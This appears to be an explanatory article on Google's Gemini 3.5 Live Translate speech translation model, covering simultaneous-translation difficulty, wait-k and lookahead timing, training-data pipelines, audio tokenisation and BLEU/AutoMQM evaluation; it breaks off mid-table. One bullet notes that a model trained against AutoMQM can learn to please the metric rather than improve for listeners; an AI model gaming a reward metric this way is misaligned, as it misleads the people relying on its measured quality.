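# Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, Google's speech-to-speech translation model

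## What Google released and why simultaneous translation is hard

Gemini 3.5 Live Translate is a Google model that translates speech in one language into speech in another. It accepts more than 70 languages, detects which one is being spoken, and speaks the translation a few seconds behind the person talking. Simultaneous translation is hard mostly because the system has to start speaking before it has received the whole sentence.

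Google released the model on 9 June 2026. Product manager Anuda Weerasinghe and software engineer Tony Lu wrote the announcement, *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*, according to the trade news site PPC Land (2026). It describes three ways to get the model. Developers received a public preview through the Gemini Live API, which streams audio to and from Google's models, and through Google AI Studio, a website for trying the models out. Selected business customers were to get a private preview in Google Meet, the video-meeting service, starting that month. Everyone else could use the model in the Google Translate app on Android and iOS, where the rollout began the same day.

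*Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) announced the successor to Gemini 3.5 Live Translate on 2 December 2026. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live* (McNeal, 2026) reported that the successor was already being added to Google Translate and Meet. In Google's tests, it starts speaking after 1.83 seconds, compared with 3.20 seconds for the previous model, according to *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (GeekRadar, 2026).

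### The name

Google's own pages call the June model Gemini 3.5 Live Translate. Developers access it with the model code gemini-3.5-live-translate-preview, which appears in Google's product page for developers, *Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*, and in Google Cloud's page of the same name. Some launch posts add "Flash" to the name. Google uses "Flash" for its faster and cheaper Gemini models and "Pro" for the larger ones, so someone who reads "Gemini 3.5 Flash Live Translate" will probably assume it is a small model derived from Gemini 3.5 Flash. Nothing on Google's pages for the model supports that.

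Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (2026), which covers the model's inputs, tests, limits and safety assessment, describes the model as "based on" Gemini 3 Pro. It refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for architecture, training data and hardware. This doesn't establish the model's size, because "based on" could mean either a copy of Gemini 3 Pro with extra training on speech or a smaller model that learned from Gemini 3 Pro's outputs.

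The "3.5", then, is best read as a release number. The successor's name seems to follow the same pattern. *Gemini 4 Live Translate*, a summary of Google's newer model card by the software directory TrustList, lists Gemini 3 Pro as the main base of that model too, despite the 4 in its name.

"Live" refers to the Live API, which also serves conversational assistants. Google's developer guide, *Live translation with Gemini Live API*, compares the two uses in a table. The assistant takes turns with the user, calls tools and follows instructions, while the translator accepts only audio and only translates. The model's name is also easy to confuse with "Live translate", a feature of the Google Translate app that runs on the model.

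### Turns, streams and delays

Simultaneous translation runs while the speaker is still talking, whereas turn-based translation starts only after the speaker has stopped. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2018) point out in *STACL* that waiting for turns roughly doubles the length of an event, while simultaneous interpreting adds a few seconds, however long the event lasts. According to the same paper, an interpreter can work this way for about 15 to 30 minutes before a colleague has to take over, and errors grow steeply after only minutes.

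Engineers build such systems in two main ways. A cascade chains together separate systems that transcribe the speech, translate the text and read the result aloud. An end-to-end model is a single model trained to turn source audio into translated audio. Researchers still build cascades. Iranzo-Sánchez, Mas-Mollà and colleagues entered one in this year's round of a long-running research competition, joining the speech recogniser Parakeet to the language model Qwen 3.5 (*MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task*, 2026).

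Cascaded and direct models have different problems with live speech. Hoang and Axelrod (2026) note in *Learning When to Commit from Partial Speech for End-to-End Simultaneous Speech Translation* that a cascade benefits from mature components, but its translation stage works from a transcript that the recogniser may still be revising. A direct model avoids this hand-over, but it gets no word boundaries and has to learn recognition, translation and timing all at once. Google calls Gemini 3.5 Live Translate an "audio-to-audio" model, which describes its input and output but not its internal design. The closest published evidence for that design is an architecture that Google described in 2025.

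Latency is the delay between source and translation, and Google measures it in two ways. Initial latency is the time from the start of the source speech to the start of the translated speech. Word-level latency is the average time from the end of a source word to the start of its translated counterpart. A system can have low initial latency but high word-level latency if it speaks one easy word early and then falls silent.

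### One German sentence

In its announcement, Google describes the model as balancing the need to wait for context, which improves quality, with the need to translate immediately to keep up with the speaker. These needs conflict more for some language pairs than others. German to English is a standard hard case, because German often puts the main verb at the end of the clause, while English usually puts it near the front.

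The German sentence "Ich habe gestern den Vertrag nicht unterschrieben" is word for word "I have yesterday the contract not signed", or in normal English "I did not sign the contract yesterday". The table shows how a system that never guesses and keeps to normal English word order would translate it.

| German word just received | English it can safely have spoken | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
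| Ich (I) | I | Everything else |
| habe (have) | I | Whether "habe" means owning something or only helps to form the past tense |
| gestern (yesterday) | I | Which past event this is |
| den (the) | I | Who or what the event involved: "den" could lead to "the contract" or to "the children" |
| Vertrag (contract) | I | What happened to the contract, and whether it happened at all |
| nicht (not) | I did not | What the speaker did not do |
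| unterschrieben (signed) | I did not sign the contract yesterday | Nothing |

The cautious system speaks one word, stays silent for four more German words, and then has to deliver nearly the whole sentence quickly. Translating the second word immediately as "have" would cause a problem one word later, because English does not allow "I have signed it yesterday". "Yesterday" comes third in German but last in English, so even a perfect translator would show a long delay on that word.

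The system can avoid some of the waiting by choosing a different English sentence. A reply in Frisano's forum thread *Simultaneous from German into any language* (2016) recommends making the sentence passive when the verb comes late. Here that gives "Yesterday the contract was … not … signed", which can be spoken almost in time with the German. This works only if the system hasn't already said "I" and the verb has a passive form. The English sentence also no longer mentions the speaker unless the system adds "by me" at the end.

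### Guessing ahead

The other way to save time is to predict. The simplest scheme with a precise definition is the "wait-k" policy of Ma and colleagues. The system receives k source words before it produces anything, and from then on produces one word for each word it receives. If n is the length of the source sentence, then by the time it chooses output word number t it has received

g(t) = min(k + t − 1, n)

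source words. Apply this to the German sentence. The second English word, "did", already commits the system to a negative, so it has to come after "nicht", the sixth German word. That requires k + 1 to be at least 6, which makes k = 5 the smallest safe setting. A fixed schedule therefore holds back even the harmless "I" until "Vertrag" has arrived. With any smaller k, the system has to choose its second word before it has received "nicht".

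Prediction of this kind often works. *STACL* gives the example of a Chinese sentence with the word order "Bush president in Moscow with Putin meet". A model with k = 2 produced "met" after four Chinese words, before the verb arrived, because its training data contained many sentences that began the same way and ended in a meeting. But a model trained only on complete sentences produced nonsense when run on the same schedule.

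A system might guess "signed" in the same way, since people often sign contracts. But nothing in "Ich habe gestern den Vertrag" hints at the "not". Most sentences are affirmative, so a system that assumes the affirmative will usually be right. When it is wrong, it has told the listener the opposite of what the speaker said. The forum user who suggested the passive considers late negation a worse problem for interpreters than the late verb. The difficulty is well known enough to be the subject of a doctoral thesis, *Rethinking anticipation* (Guarini, 2023), with an experiment in which nine professional interpreters worked from German into English at different speeds.

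### What a wrong guess costs

A system might receive "Ich habe gestern den Vertrag" and speak "I signed the contract yesterday" before the next word, "nicht" ("not"), shows that the translation is wrong. Live captions could replace the line with a brief flicker, but speech can't be taken back once the listener has heard it. The system can leave the false statement uncorrected or add a correction, which delays the rest of the translation because the speaker keeps talking.

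*Don't Until the Final Verb Wait* (Grissom, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2014) gives a small example of the first outcome. The German sentence "Er wurde gestern renoviert" refers to a thing, so the correct translation is "It was renovated yesterday". The system translates "Er" as "He", then predicts the wrong final verb and adds "was designed". When the real verb arrives, the system translates the full sentence correctly, but it can't change the words it has already output, so the result is "He was designed yesterday".

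To address this, they trained the system to learn when to use a prediction. After each German word, it could wait, commit to a translation of what it had so far, or translate using a predicted next word or final verb. It chose verbs from only the 100 most frequent and handled only sentences with a single main verb, so it was more a demonstration than a usable interpreter.

Later systems base the wait on their confidence in the next word. *STACL* fixed the wait in advance, but in *Hidden Markov Transformer for Simultaneous Machine Translation* (2023) it depends on the sentence. One of its test sentences begins "Sie schienen einen Autounfall zu erwarten" ("They seemed to expect a car crash"), again with the important verb last. The model produced "they seemed to" almost at once. Its next candidate word had a confidence of only 0.09, so it waited and produced "expect" after "erwarten" had come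 in. Hoang and Axelrod use a comparable rule for speech. After every two-second block of audio, their model adds its best next word only if that word's probability exceeds the probability of stopping by a set margin. Raising the margin makes the system slower and more conservative.

### How much waiting buys

Ma and colleagues measured how much quality drops when a model starts translating Chinese into English before the sentence ends. They used BLEU, a score based on overlap with human translations. Models trained and tested at the same lag of k words scored 34.1 at k = 1, 37.8 at k = 5 and 41.0 at k = 9, while a model that waited for the full sentence scored 43.2. A model trained only on full sentences but run one word behind scored 21.8. BLEU probably understates the harm, since a missing "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning but removes only a few matching words.

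Those systems translated text. *All In Good Time* (Hussein, Albasiri and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend in speech-to-speech translation from Spanish into English. When the model received speech in pieces averaging 0.4 seconds, the text of its translations scored 12.1 BLEU. The score rose to 24.0 at 0.9 seconds and 27.8 at 1.5 seconds. The researchers had cut the speech so that even the shortest pieces contained, in theory, the Spanish words needed for the matching English, so grammar alone does not explain why the model translated better with more context.

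The same paper offers a fairer way to count delay. For each translated word, Hussein and colleagues count only the time after the speaker finished the last source word it depends on. By this measure, a translator that says "did" right after "nicht" has no delay on that word, even though five words have gone by since "Ich". Google's two measures don't adjust for word order, so a figure for German into English can't be compared directly with one for a pair with similar word order.

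A lag of a few seconds is enough for the contract sentence, which takes perhaps three seconds to say, but a slightly longer sentence can be too long for it. Adding that the landlady had sent the contract on Monday makes "nicht" the fourteenth word: "Ich habe gestern den Vertrag, den mir die Vermieterin am Montag geschickt hatte, nicht unterschrieben." A system that has already spoken "I" must leave a long silence, find another way to continue the English sentence, or guess.

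## How Google's live speech translation works

The architecture Google described in 2025 belongs to an earlier model, which ran in Google Meet and on the Pixel 10 phone. Google has not said how much of that design Gemini 3.5 Live Translate keeps, and has published little else about how the later model works internally.

### What Google has disclosed about the June 2026 model

The June model accepts up to 128K tokens of audio and produces up to 64K tokens of audio and text, according to Google DeepMind's model card. Tokens are the units this kind of model takes in and predicts. A text token is usually a word or part of one. An audio token is a number that represents part of a short slice of sound, and a model can predict it the same way it predicts words.

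The only guide to the architecture is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), which describes a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, predict each token by weighing the tokens before it. A mixture-of-experts transformer contains many parallel sections, called experts, and learns to send each token through only a few of them. This reduces the computation per token, which should help a model keep pace with speech.

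The same card lists the training data only by category, without quantities, and doesn't mention translated speech. Google trained Gemini 3 Pro first on web documents, text, code, images, video and audio, including speech, and then on data for instruction tuning, human preferences and reinforcement learning. The data came from public datasets, web crawling, licensing deals, Google's users (subject to its terms and their settings) and AI models. Google removed duplicates and filtered the data for safety and quality.

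Gemini 3 Pro accepts audio but produces only text. Google's developer page *Gemini 3 Pro Preview* lists audio generation and the Live API as unsupported, and Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro* says Google did not design the model with audio understanding as a priority. Google must therefore have added speech output and live stream processing for Live Translate, but it has not said how.

Google DeepMind's revised model card of August 2026, *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)*, still doesn't give the model's size, and it again refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for architecture and training data. It describes the audio models as cost-efficient and fast, which sounds more like a Flash-sized model than a Pro-sized one. It also calls the audio abilities "additional outputs of Gemini" and adds text to the list of inputs that Live Translate accepts.

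### From cascades to direct models

*Real-time speech-to-speech translation* (Misiunas and Ablavatski, 2025), published on Google's research site that November, gives the fuller account, which covers the 2025 model. Slator's *Google Reveals ‘Secret Sauce’ Behind Its AI Live Speech Translation* (2025) pointed out that the system had already been running in Meet and on Pixel 10 phones for months.

Google built its live speech translation to replace cascades, which translate speech in separate stages. Misiunas and Ablavatski say that cascades took four to five seconds, accumulated errors from stage to stage and spoke in a generic voice. *How AI made Meet's language translation possible*, a September 2025 Google article about the same project, says that earlier systems often had a delay of 10 to 20 seconds. The size of the improvement therefore depends on which earlier system is used for comparison,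 and neither source names the systems behind its figure.

Google had been working on direct models since at least 2019. In *Introducing Translatotron*, Jia and Weiss (2019) presented what they believed was the first model to translate speech in one language directly into speech in another. Translatotron worked on spectrograms, grids that record how strong each frequency is at each moment. One network turned the source spectrogram into a spectrogram of the translation, and a second, separately trained network turned that into sound. An optional third network captured the character of the speaker's voice. During training, the main network also had to predict transcripts in both languages, but it used no text when translating.

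Translatotron scored lower than a cascade, which chains speech translation and speech synthesis, but later versions closed much of the gap. *SimulTron* (Agranovich, Nachmani and colleagues, 2024) compared several Google systems on Spanish-to-English conversation. The original Translatotron scored 50.4 BLEU and its 2021 successor 55.6, while the cascade scored 58.8. All of these systems translated complete recordings, so the comparison doesn't cover live speech.

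A direct model that keeps the speaker's voice needs training pairs with the same voice on both sides, and recording them would take many fluent bilingual speakers. *Translatotron 2* (2021) introduced the idea of synthesising the translated half of each pair in the source speaker's voice instead. The Meet model later used the same idea.

### Making the training examples

The Meet model needed pairs in which the translated speech is also timed to match the original. Google creates them in the following steps.

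1. Google gathers recordings from varied sources, including some that text-to-speech models generated. It keeps clips with a single speaker of the source language and an acceptable noise level.
2. A speech recogniser transcribes each clip.
3. A forced-alignment algorithm works out when each word of the transcript occurs in the audio. ("Forced" means that the algorithm takes the words as given and looks only for their times.) Google discards any stretch where this fails.
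4. A machine translation system translates the transcript, and automatic filters check the result against the original.
5. A further alignment step links words in the transcript to words in the translation, for example "unterschrieben" to "sign".
6. A speech synthesiser reads the translation aloud, imitating the original speaker's voice.
7. Forced alignment runs again, now on the synthetic speech, to find when each translated word occurs.

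Google then combines the three alignments to find when the speaker said "unterschrieben", which English word translates it and when that word occurs in the synthetic audio. It uses the overlaps to compute masks, which mark how the source and target audio correspond. The masks guide the calculation of the loss, the error score that training tries to reduce. Misiunas and Ablavatski don't give the exact rule, but such masks usually leave some predictions out of the score so that training doesn't penalise the model for words it couldn't reasonably be expected to get right.

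Finally, Google filters out pairs that have invalid overlaps or whose translations don't meet its delay requirements. The model trains on the remaining pairs in chunks of up to 60 seconds. Google also alters some of the audio, for example by adding reverberation or lowering the sample rate, presumably so that the model works with poor microphones and in rooms with poor acoustics.

The pipeline that produces the training targets is itself a cascade of a recogniser, a translator and a synthesiser. Because it doesn't run live, it can translate whole sentences and discard bad results. The direct model then learns to reproduce the good results live. It also learns any translation mistakes that get past the filters, since the targets come from machine translation rather than human interpreters.

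As a side effect, the delay filter probably rejects some pairs in which the German verb comes late. In the three-second contract sentence, "Ich habe gestern den Vertrag nicht unterschrieben", the synthetic English might start two seconds after the German and reach "sign" 0.7 seconds later. "Sign" would then start 2.7 seconds into the German, while the speaker is still saying "unterschrieben", and a strict filter would reject the pair. If the German also had a relative clause about the landlady in the middle, "sign" would come several seconds too early.

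A Spanish sentence with nearly English word order would easily pass this kind of filter. The filter therefore removes more of the sentences that need heavy reordering and leaves few examples of it in the training data. This may be one reason the Meet model translated most expressions literally, as Google's team said in September 2025.

### Sound as tokens

The model has two main parts, both made of transformer blocks. A streaming encoder summarises the last 10 seconds of source audio. A streaming, autoregressive decoder predicts the translated audio from that summary and its own earlier predictions. The design builds on AudioLM, a Google framework that generates audio the way language models generate text.

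To predict sound like text, the model needs sound in the form of tokens. Google uses residual vector quantisation, or RVQ, which describes each slice of audio in layers. The first token picks the entry in a fixed list (a codebook) that comes closest to the slice. The second token picks an entry from another codebook that comes closest to the error left over, and so on:

slice ≈ c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₆

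Here each c is the codebook entry that one token stands for. For example, to describe the number 7.3, the first codebook might contain multiples of five, of which the closest is 5. That leaves 2.3. The second codebook contains whole numbers and adds 2, and the third contains tenths and adds 0.3. Real codebook entries are long lists of numbers, but the early tokens likewise carry most of the information and the later ones refine it. The decoder predicts the tokens in that order, and a separate program, Google's SpectroStream codec, turns the sum of their entries back into sound.

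According to Misiunas and Ablavatski, 16 tokens are typically enough to represent 100 milliseconds of high-quality audio. Each second of translated speech therefore takes 160 audio tokens, while a text translation of the same second would need only a handful. The decoder has to produce the audio tokens in real time, so Google speeds it up by storing many of the model's numbers at low precision (eight or even four bits).

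At each step the decoder also predicts one text token, which makes the matching sound easier to predict because it indicates which word is being spoken. The text also lets Google score translations without first running a speech recogniser on the output, but this score misses any case where the audio differs from the text.

The model takes ten steps a second, but speech has perhaps three words a second, so most steps have no new word. Google doesn't explain how its model fills them. *DIAL-S2ST* (2026) describes one solution, used in a family of models from outside Google that have parallel text and audio tokens. These models put padding tokens in the text stream until the next word is due. Padding means "wait", so the model learns both what to say and when to say it through the same predictions.

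The encoder's 10-second window limits the context available for translation. Niklas Blum, a director of product management at Google, said in a January 2026 interview, heise online's *Google Real-Time Translator*, that the model could not process meaning outside that window. Suppose a German speaker mentions the contract and says 12 seconds later, "Er liegt noch auf dem Tisch". "Er" refers to the contract, so the English should be "It is still on the table". But the mention of the contract is now outside the window, so the model can't use it to choose between "it" and "he".

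### The two-second shift

Lookahead is how much source speech a model receives before it must produce the matching translation. Google sets it during training by moving the target tokens later in time. If the training data pairs a slice of German with a slice of English at the same moment, shifting the English 20 slices later gives the model two more seconds of German before it must produce that English.

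Misiunas and Ablavatski describe this in words. Written as a formula, it comes to roughly

loss = − Σ m(t) · log p( y(t − d) | x(t − 99), …, x(t), earlier output )

Here x(t) is the source audio in slice t, y holds the target tokens before the shift, d is the shift in slices and m(t) is the mask. With d = 20, the 10-second window covers the two seconds after the matching point and the eight seconds before it. Changing the lookahead requires changing d and training the model on the shifted data.

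The "2-second delay" that Google advertised covers only this built-in wait. The full delay also includes the time the model takes to compute its output and, in a Meet call, the time the audio takes to travel.

Google tested how the shift affects quality for Spanish and English by training with different lookaheads and scoring the results in BLEU. BLEU counts how many of the translation's single words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also appear in a human reference translation:

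BLEU = 100 · B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Each p is the share of runs of that length that match. B is a penalty for translations shorter than the reference. If the translation has c words and the reference has r, B equals e^(1 − r/c) when c is less than r, and 1 otherwise.

If the reference is "I did not sign the contract yesterday" and the system outputs "I did sign the contract yesterday", the translation states the opposite but still scores 51 out of 100 on BLEU. All six of its words match the reference, as do four of its five two-word sequences, two of its four three-word sequences and one of its three four-word sequences. The score also includes a penalty for being shorter than the reference. Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, where one such error would barely change the score.

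In Google's test, a longer lookahead gave better translations. Agranovich and colleagues measured the same trade-off between delay and quality in SimulTron, an earlier Google model that they trained to translate Spanish into English. SimulTron ran on a Pixel 7 Pro phone and had an adjustable fixed delay.

| SimulTron version | BLEU | Naturalness, rated by listeners from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1-second delay | 47.8 | 3.04 |
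| 2-second delay | 50.0 | 3.14 |
| 3-second delay | 51.2 | 3.35 |
| Full recording available | 57.4 | 3.58 |

Increasing the delay from one second to two gained 2.2 points, and increasing it from two to three gained only 1.2. This is consistent with choosing a delay of about two seconds, but the figures overstate the benefit of waiting alone. In SimulTron, the same setting controls both the delay and how far back the decoder can look, so the one-second version could also look back the least. The version with the full recording also used a different encoder and decoder.

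### Why two seconds suited these languages

Google chose the two-second delay to suit conversation rather than grammar. Huib Kleinhout, who leads product management for audio quality in Meet, said in Google's September article that two to three seconds was "sort of a sweet spot". Listeners found faster translation hard to understand, and slower translation didn't work for natural conversation. The team then had to find languages it could translate within that delay.

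The model translated Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and German to and from English. In the first four, the verb and its object usually come in the same order as in English, so the words needed for the next piece of translation tend to arrive within two seconds. The Meet team found these four easier to add than German, because of German's grammar and idioms.

In *Textless Streaming Speech-to-Speech Translation using Semantic Speech Tokens*, Zhao, Moritz and colleagues (2024) at Meta built a direct model that processes speech in blocks and tested how more context affected it. They lengthened each block from 0.8 to 1.28 seconds and the following audio available to the model from 0.16 to 0.24 seconds. Scores for translation into English rose by 0.5 BLEU from Spanish, 0.4 from French and 1.6 from German, while average delay grew by 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. The researchers suggest that German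 gained more because it has longer words and more reordering. German still scored far lower than the other two languages, at 17.8 against nearly 26, so the extra context closed only a small part of the gap.

In a master's thesis comparing four rules for when to translate, Wadhawan (2023) similarly found that languages structured like English gave a better trade-off between delay and quality. This suggests that a fixed delay would work poorly for languages such as Japanese, where the verb normally ends the sentence. With a two-second delay, the model would have to predict the verb in any sentence of ordinary length. A delay long enough for Japanese would make Spanish translation needlessly slow.

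### What deciding when to speak would add

Misiunas and Ablavatski write that their architecture allows the model "to decide when to output translations", and Blum used almost the same words in his interview. This seems to conflict with a fixed delay. The most likely explanation is that the model produces a slice of output for every slice of input but can fill it with silence, and has learned from the timed examples where silence belongs. It can't extend the delay to four seconds for a particular sentence that needs it. Google listed a more dynamic lookahead as future work, citing languages with word orders very different from English.

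*Overcoming Latency Bottlenecks in On-Device Speech Translation* (Ahmed, Seide and colleagues, 2025) describes a cascade system from Meta that runs on the user's device. After each source word, a small added network chooses whether to read another word or write a word of the translation.

To train that network, they needed examples of correct choices, and they took them from an ordinary translation model that sees the full sentence. Such a model has attention weights, which indicate how much each source word contributed to each translated word. For translated word i, they add up the weights from the start of the sentence:

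a(i,1) + a(i,2) + … + a(i,j) ≥ γ

At the first j that satisfies this condition, the model has received enough to write word i. The threshold γ lies between 0 and 1, and at 1 the system waits for the full sentence. The source word with the largest weight must also have arrived, and no word may come before the one that precedes it in the translation.

To use invented weights as an example, "I" in the contract sentence might draw 0.9 of its weight from "Ich". With γ = 0.6, the system could say "I" after hearing one word. "Sign" might draw 0.8 from "unterschrieben" and 0.2 from everything before it. Its sum would stay at or below 0.2 until the last word, so the system should keep reading. A second threshold lets an operator make the finished system faster or more careful without retraining it.

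Ahmed and colleagues also argue that fixed schedules make it hard to build one model for many languages, because the right wait differs by language pair and direction. But they tested only English with Spanish, French and Italian, pairs they chose because these offer the most opportunities for simultaneous translation. Their tests don't show that the method copes with verbs that come late in a sentence.

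Direct models can also learn variable timing. Hibiki, the French-to-English system in *High-Fidelity Simultaneous Speech-To-Speech Translation* (2025), learns it from examples. Its developers used a text translation model to set the delay for each word in those examples.

### From the Meet model to Gemini

By late 2025 Google was also developing live translation inside Gemini itself. Google Cloud's documentation describes an experimental, invitation-only model called gemini-2.5-flash-s2st-exp-11-2025. It processed audio continuously and returned three streams: a transcript of the source, a translated text and translated speech in a voice matching the speaker's. These outputs could come from a cascade or from a single model that predicts text and audio tokens side by side. The documentation lists more than 200 languages, including Latin and Sanskrit, so the list probably shows which languages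 the model accepted rather than which it translated well.

A public version followed in December 2025. *Improved Gemini audio models for powerful voice interactions*, by Xu and Sainath, announced live speech translation as a test feature in the Google Translate app, with more than 70 languages and 2,000 language pairs. They credited this coverage to Gemini's general knowledge and multilingual ability, combined with its direct processing and production of audio. The Meet model had covered five languages paired with English, each with its own manufactured data.

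Meet had not yet moved to this approach a month later, when Blum said in an interview that Google was using "specialized models for translation and Gemini for speech generation". This is hard to reconcile with the November description, in which one model does both jobs and Gemini isn't mentioned. He may have meant that Gemini generated the synthetic speech for training, or that Google had changed the system since November. Elsewhere in the interview, he repeated details of the November design, including the 10-second window and the two-second delay.

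Gemini 3.5 Live Translate was probably developed from the Gemini line of models. When Google launched it in June 2026, it advertised more than 70 languages and more than 2,000 combinations, the same figures as in December, and again promised to preserve "intonation, pacing and pitch". Google also announced that the model would replace the one used for speech translation in Meet.

| | Meet and Pixel 10 model (2025) | Gemini 3.5 Live Translate (June 2026) |
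|---|---|---|
| Starting point | AudioLM framework | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Source speech available to it | Last 10 seconds | Up to 128K tokens; length in seconds undisclosed |
| Output | 16 audio tokens and one text token per 100 milliseconds | Audio and text; tokens per second undisclosed |
| Wait before translating | Two seconds, set in training | "A few seconds"; method undisclosed |
| Source of translated speech for training | Machine translation, read out by a synthesiser | Undisclosed |

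The June model likely shares some features with the older Meet model. Google states its output limit in tokens for audio and text together, so it very probably predicts sound as tokens. It also returns a transcript with the translated speech. The text guided the audio in the Meet model, but Google doesn't say whether it does in the June model.

The 10-second window is probably gone. Even at 160 tokens a second, 128K tokens would hold more than 13 minutes of speech, enough to connect "er" with a contract mentioned much earlier, though the model may not use that history well. At the same rate, the 64K-token output limit would be reached in about seven minutes, which is short for the lessons and meetings Google intends it for. This suggests that either the June model uses fewer tokens per second of sound or the limit doesn't apply to a whole session.

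The fixed two-second wait is the earlier feature least likely to remain in the June model. One delay could hardly suit more than 2,000 language combinations, and Google says the model balances waiting for context against keeping up. That description covers the intended behaviour, but not whether the model explicitly chooses when to read or write, as Meta's system does, or learns its pauses from timed examples.

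## Google's measurements of quality, delay and naturalness

Google tests its live translation models for translation quality, delay and how natural the voice sounds. In June 2026, Google DeepMind defined these measures in the model card for Gemini 3.5 Live Translate but gave no results. In the August revision, it dropped the definitions and referred readers to a separate page on evaluations and methods.

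Results for the June model came out in December with those of its successor, Gemini 4 Live Translate. GeekRadar published the fullest account, using figures from Google DeepMind's evaluation report on the newer model.

| Measure | Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | Gemini 4 Live Translate |
|---|---|---|
| Initial latency | 3.20 seconds | 1.83 seconds |
| Word-level latency | 4.00 seconds | 4.81 seconds |
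| Translation quality, out of 1 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The newer model starts speaking 43% sooner and translates better, but its words arrive 20% later on average. Much of the launch coverage left out the longer average delay. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Live and Live Translate* (Faisal, 2026) gives only the time each model takes to start speaking, and TMTPost's *谷歌发布两款Gemini 4语音模型，实时翻译起播缩短至不到2秒* rounds those times to "over three seconds" and "under two". Readers of only those reports would probably conclude that the new model is faster throughout.

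### The December release and its test

Google ran both models through the Live API on 1,500 segments of speech in 12 language pairs. GeekRadar names three of the pairs: English to Hindi, English to Japanese and German to English. Hindi and Japanese normally put the verb last, so the test includes some of the harder cases for simultaneous translation.

GeekRadar gives no scores for other companies' systems. Faisal reports that Google claims the highest speaker similarity "among tested models", which suggests that Google tested some rivals, but he doesn't name them or give their scores. Speaker similarity is how closely the translated voice resembles the original speaker's, and it doesn't measure the quality or speed of the translation.

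The launch reports also give a figure of 0.39 seconds for Gemini 4 Live, the turn-taking assistant Google released the same day. This figure is easy to mistake for a translation delay.

Gemini 4 Live Translate covers more than 70 languages, like the June model. Faisal counts 4,900 language pairs, whereas Google advertised more than 2,000 combinations in June. Most of that increase could come from counting each direction separately. Seventy languages form 2,415 pairs if German–English and English–German count as one, and 4,830 if they count as two.

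The new model has the same input and output limits as the old one, according to TrustList, and the same main base model. The better quality score therefore probably comes from changes in training or timing rather than a more capable base model.

Google is also adding the new model to smart glasses, which go on sale in the United States on 10 December. Google says it has also improved echo handling on phones, where the microphone can pick up the translation from the loudspeaker and cause the app to translate its own output.

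### How AutoMQM scores a translation

Google measures translation quality with AutoMQM, an automatic version of a procedure that professional translators carry out by hand. In the manual procedure, Multidimensional Quality Metrics or MQM, a translator compares the source with the translation and marks every stretch that contains an error. The translator labels each error by type, such as omission, mistranslation or bad grammar, and by severity. Under the weights that translation researchers commonly use, a minor error costs one point and a major error costs five:

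penalty = 5 × (major errors) + 1 × (minor errors)

*The Devil Is in the Errors* (Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023) introduced AutoMQM, which uses a large language model instead of human experts to mark translation errors. The prompt contains the source text, the translation and a few examples marked by human experts. The model returns a list of errors with their types and severities, and a formula turns the list into a score.

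This measure suits live translation better than BLEU does, as the earlier sentence about the contract shows. Its reference translation is "I did not sign the contract yesterday".

| System's output | Meaning | BLEU | MQM penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| I did not sign the agreement yesterday | Correct | 64 | 0 |
| I did sign the contract yesterday | Opposite | 51 | 5 |

A correct translation loses 36 BLEU points for using "agreement" where the reference has "contract". A translation that reverses the meaning by omitting "not" loses only 13 points more. A human marker would accept the first translation and mark a major error in the second. AutoMQM should give the same result if the language model detects the missing "not".

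There is fairly good evidence that language models notice such things, at least in written text. Fernandes and colleagues tested AutoMQM with Google's PaLM 2 models and found that it agreed with human judgements better than asking the same models for a score did, with especially large gains for the bigger models. The errors it marked also tended to overlap with those that people had marked. Kocmi and Federmann (2023) then built a similar method, *GEMBA-MQM*, using OpenAI's GPT-4, and it ranked translation systems in nearly the same order as human experts did. They still advised researchers against using it to demonstrate progress, because OpenAI can change GPT-4 at any time.

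Ranking systems is easier than judging single sentences, because many of the judge's mistakes cancel out over a large test set. *From Jack of All Trades to Master of One* (Finkelstein et al., 2024) found that AutoMQM located individual errors much more accurately when its prompt included human ratings of other translations of the same sentence. Such ratings exist for a few heavily studied language pairs, but probably not for most of the combinations that Google offers.

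Google's use of AutoMQM compares averages over 1,500 segments, which is the kind of task it does best. But some features of this case weaken the evidence:

- AutoMQM reads text, so someone first has to turn the translated speech into text. If Google used the model's own transcript, the score misses words that the voice garbled. If it used a speech recogniser, the recogniser's mistakes count against the translation. Google DeepMind's June card doesn't specify which.
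- Google ran its own internal version of the metric, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test exactly. If the judge is itself a Gemini model, it may also share the translator's misunderstandings and overlook the resulting errors.
- Google has used AutoMQM to train some of its text translation models, by rewarding translations in which it marked fewer errors. A model trained this way can learn to please the metric without improving as much for human listeners. Neither card for the June model mentions such training.

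### What 0.54 out of 1 means

An MQM penalty has no upper limit, since a long, bad translation can contain any number of errors. Google must have converted the penalties to get a score out of 1, but GeekRadar doesn't give the method. It warns only that a score of 0.64 doesn't mean the model translated 64% of the words correctly.

A score of 0.54 could mean very different experiences for users, depending on how Google calculated it. Under one hypothetical method, Google subtracts each segment's penalty from 25 and divides the result by 25, so 0.54 means an average penalty of 11.5 points, equivalent to a little more than two major errors per segment. Under another hypothetical method, the score is the share of segments without a major error, so 46% of segments contain at least one and the rest are more or less fine.

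The comparison between the two models is more reliable than either score alone. The shortfall from a perfect score fell from 0.46 to 0.36, or by about a fifth. This drop is too large to be due to chance in which segments Google chose. If each segment scores between 0 and 1 and the segments are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is at most about 0.035, while the measured difference is 0.10.

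### Two measures of delay

Google measures initial latency with voice activity detection, software that finds where a recording contains speech. The software detects speech regardless of its meaning, so a model that immediately said a filler word such as "Well" before each translation would get an excellent result.

Word-level latency is an average over all matched words, so one system can have lower initial latency than another but higher word-level latency. In this example, a speaker starts at 0 and says four words, which two systems translate. All times are in seconds.

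| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
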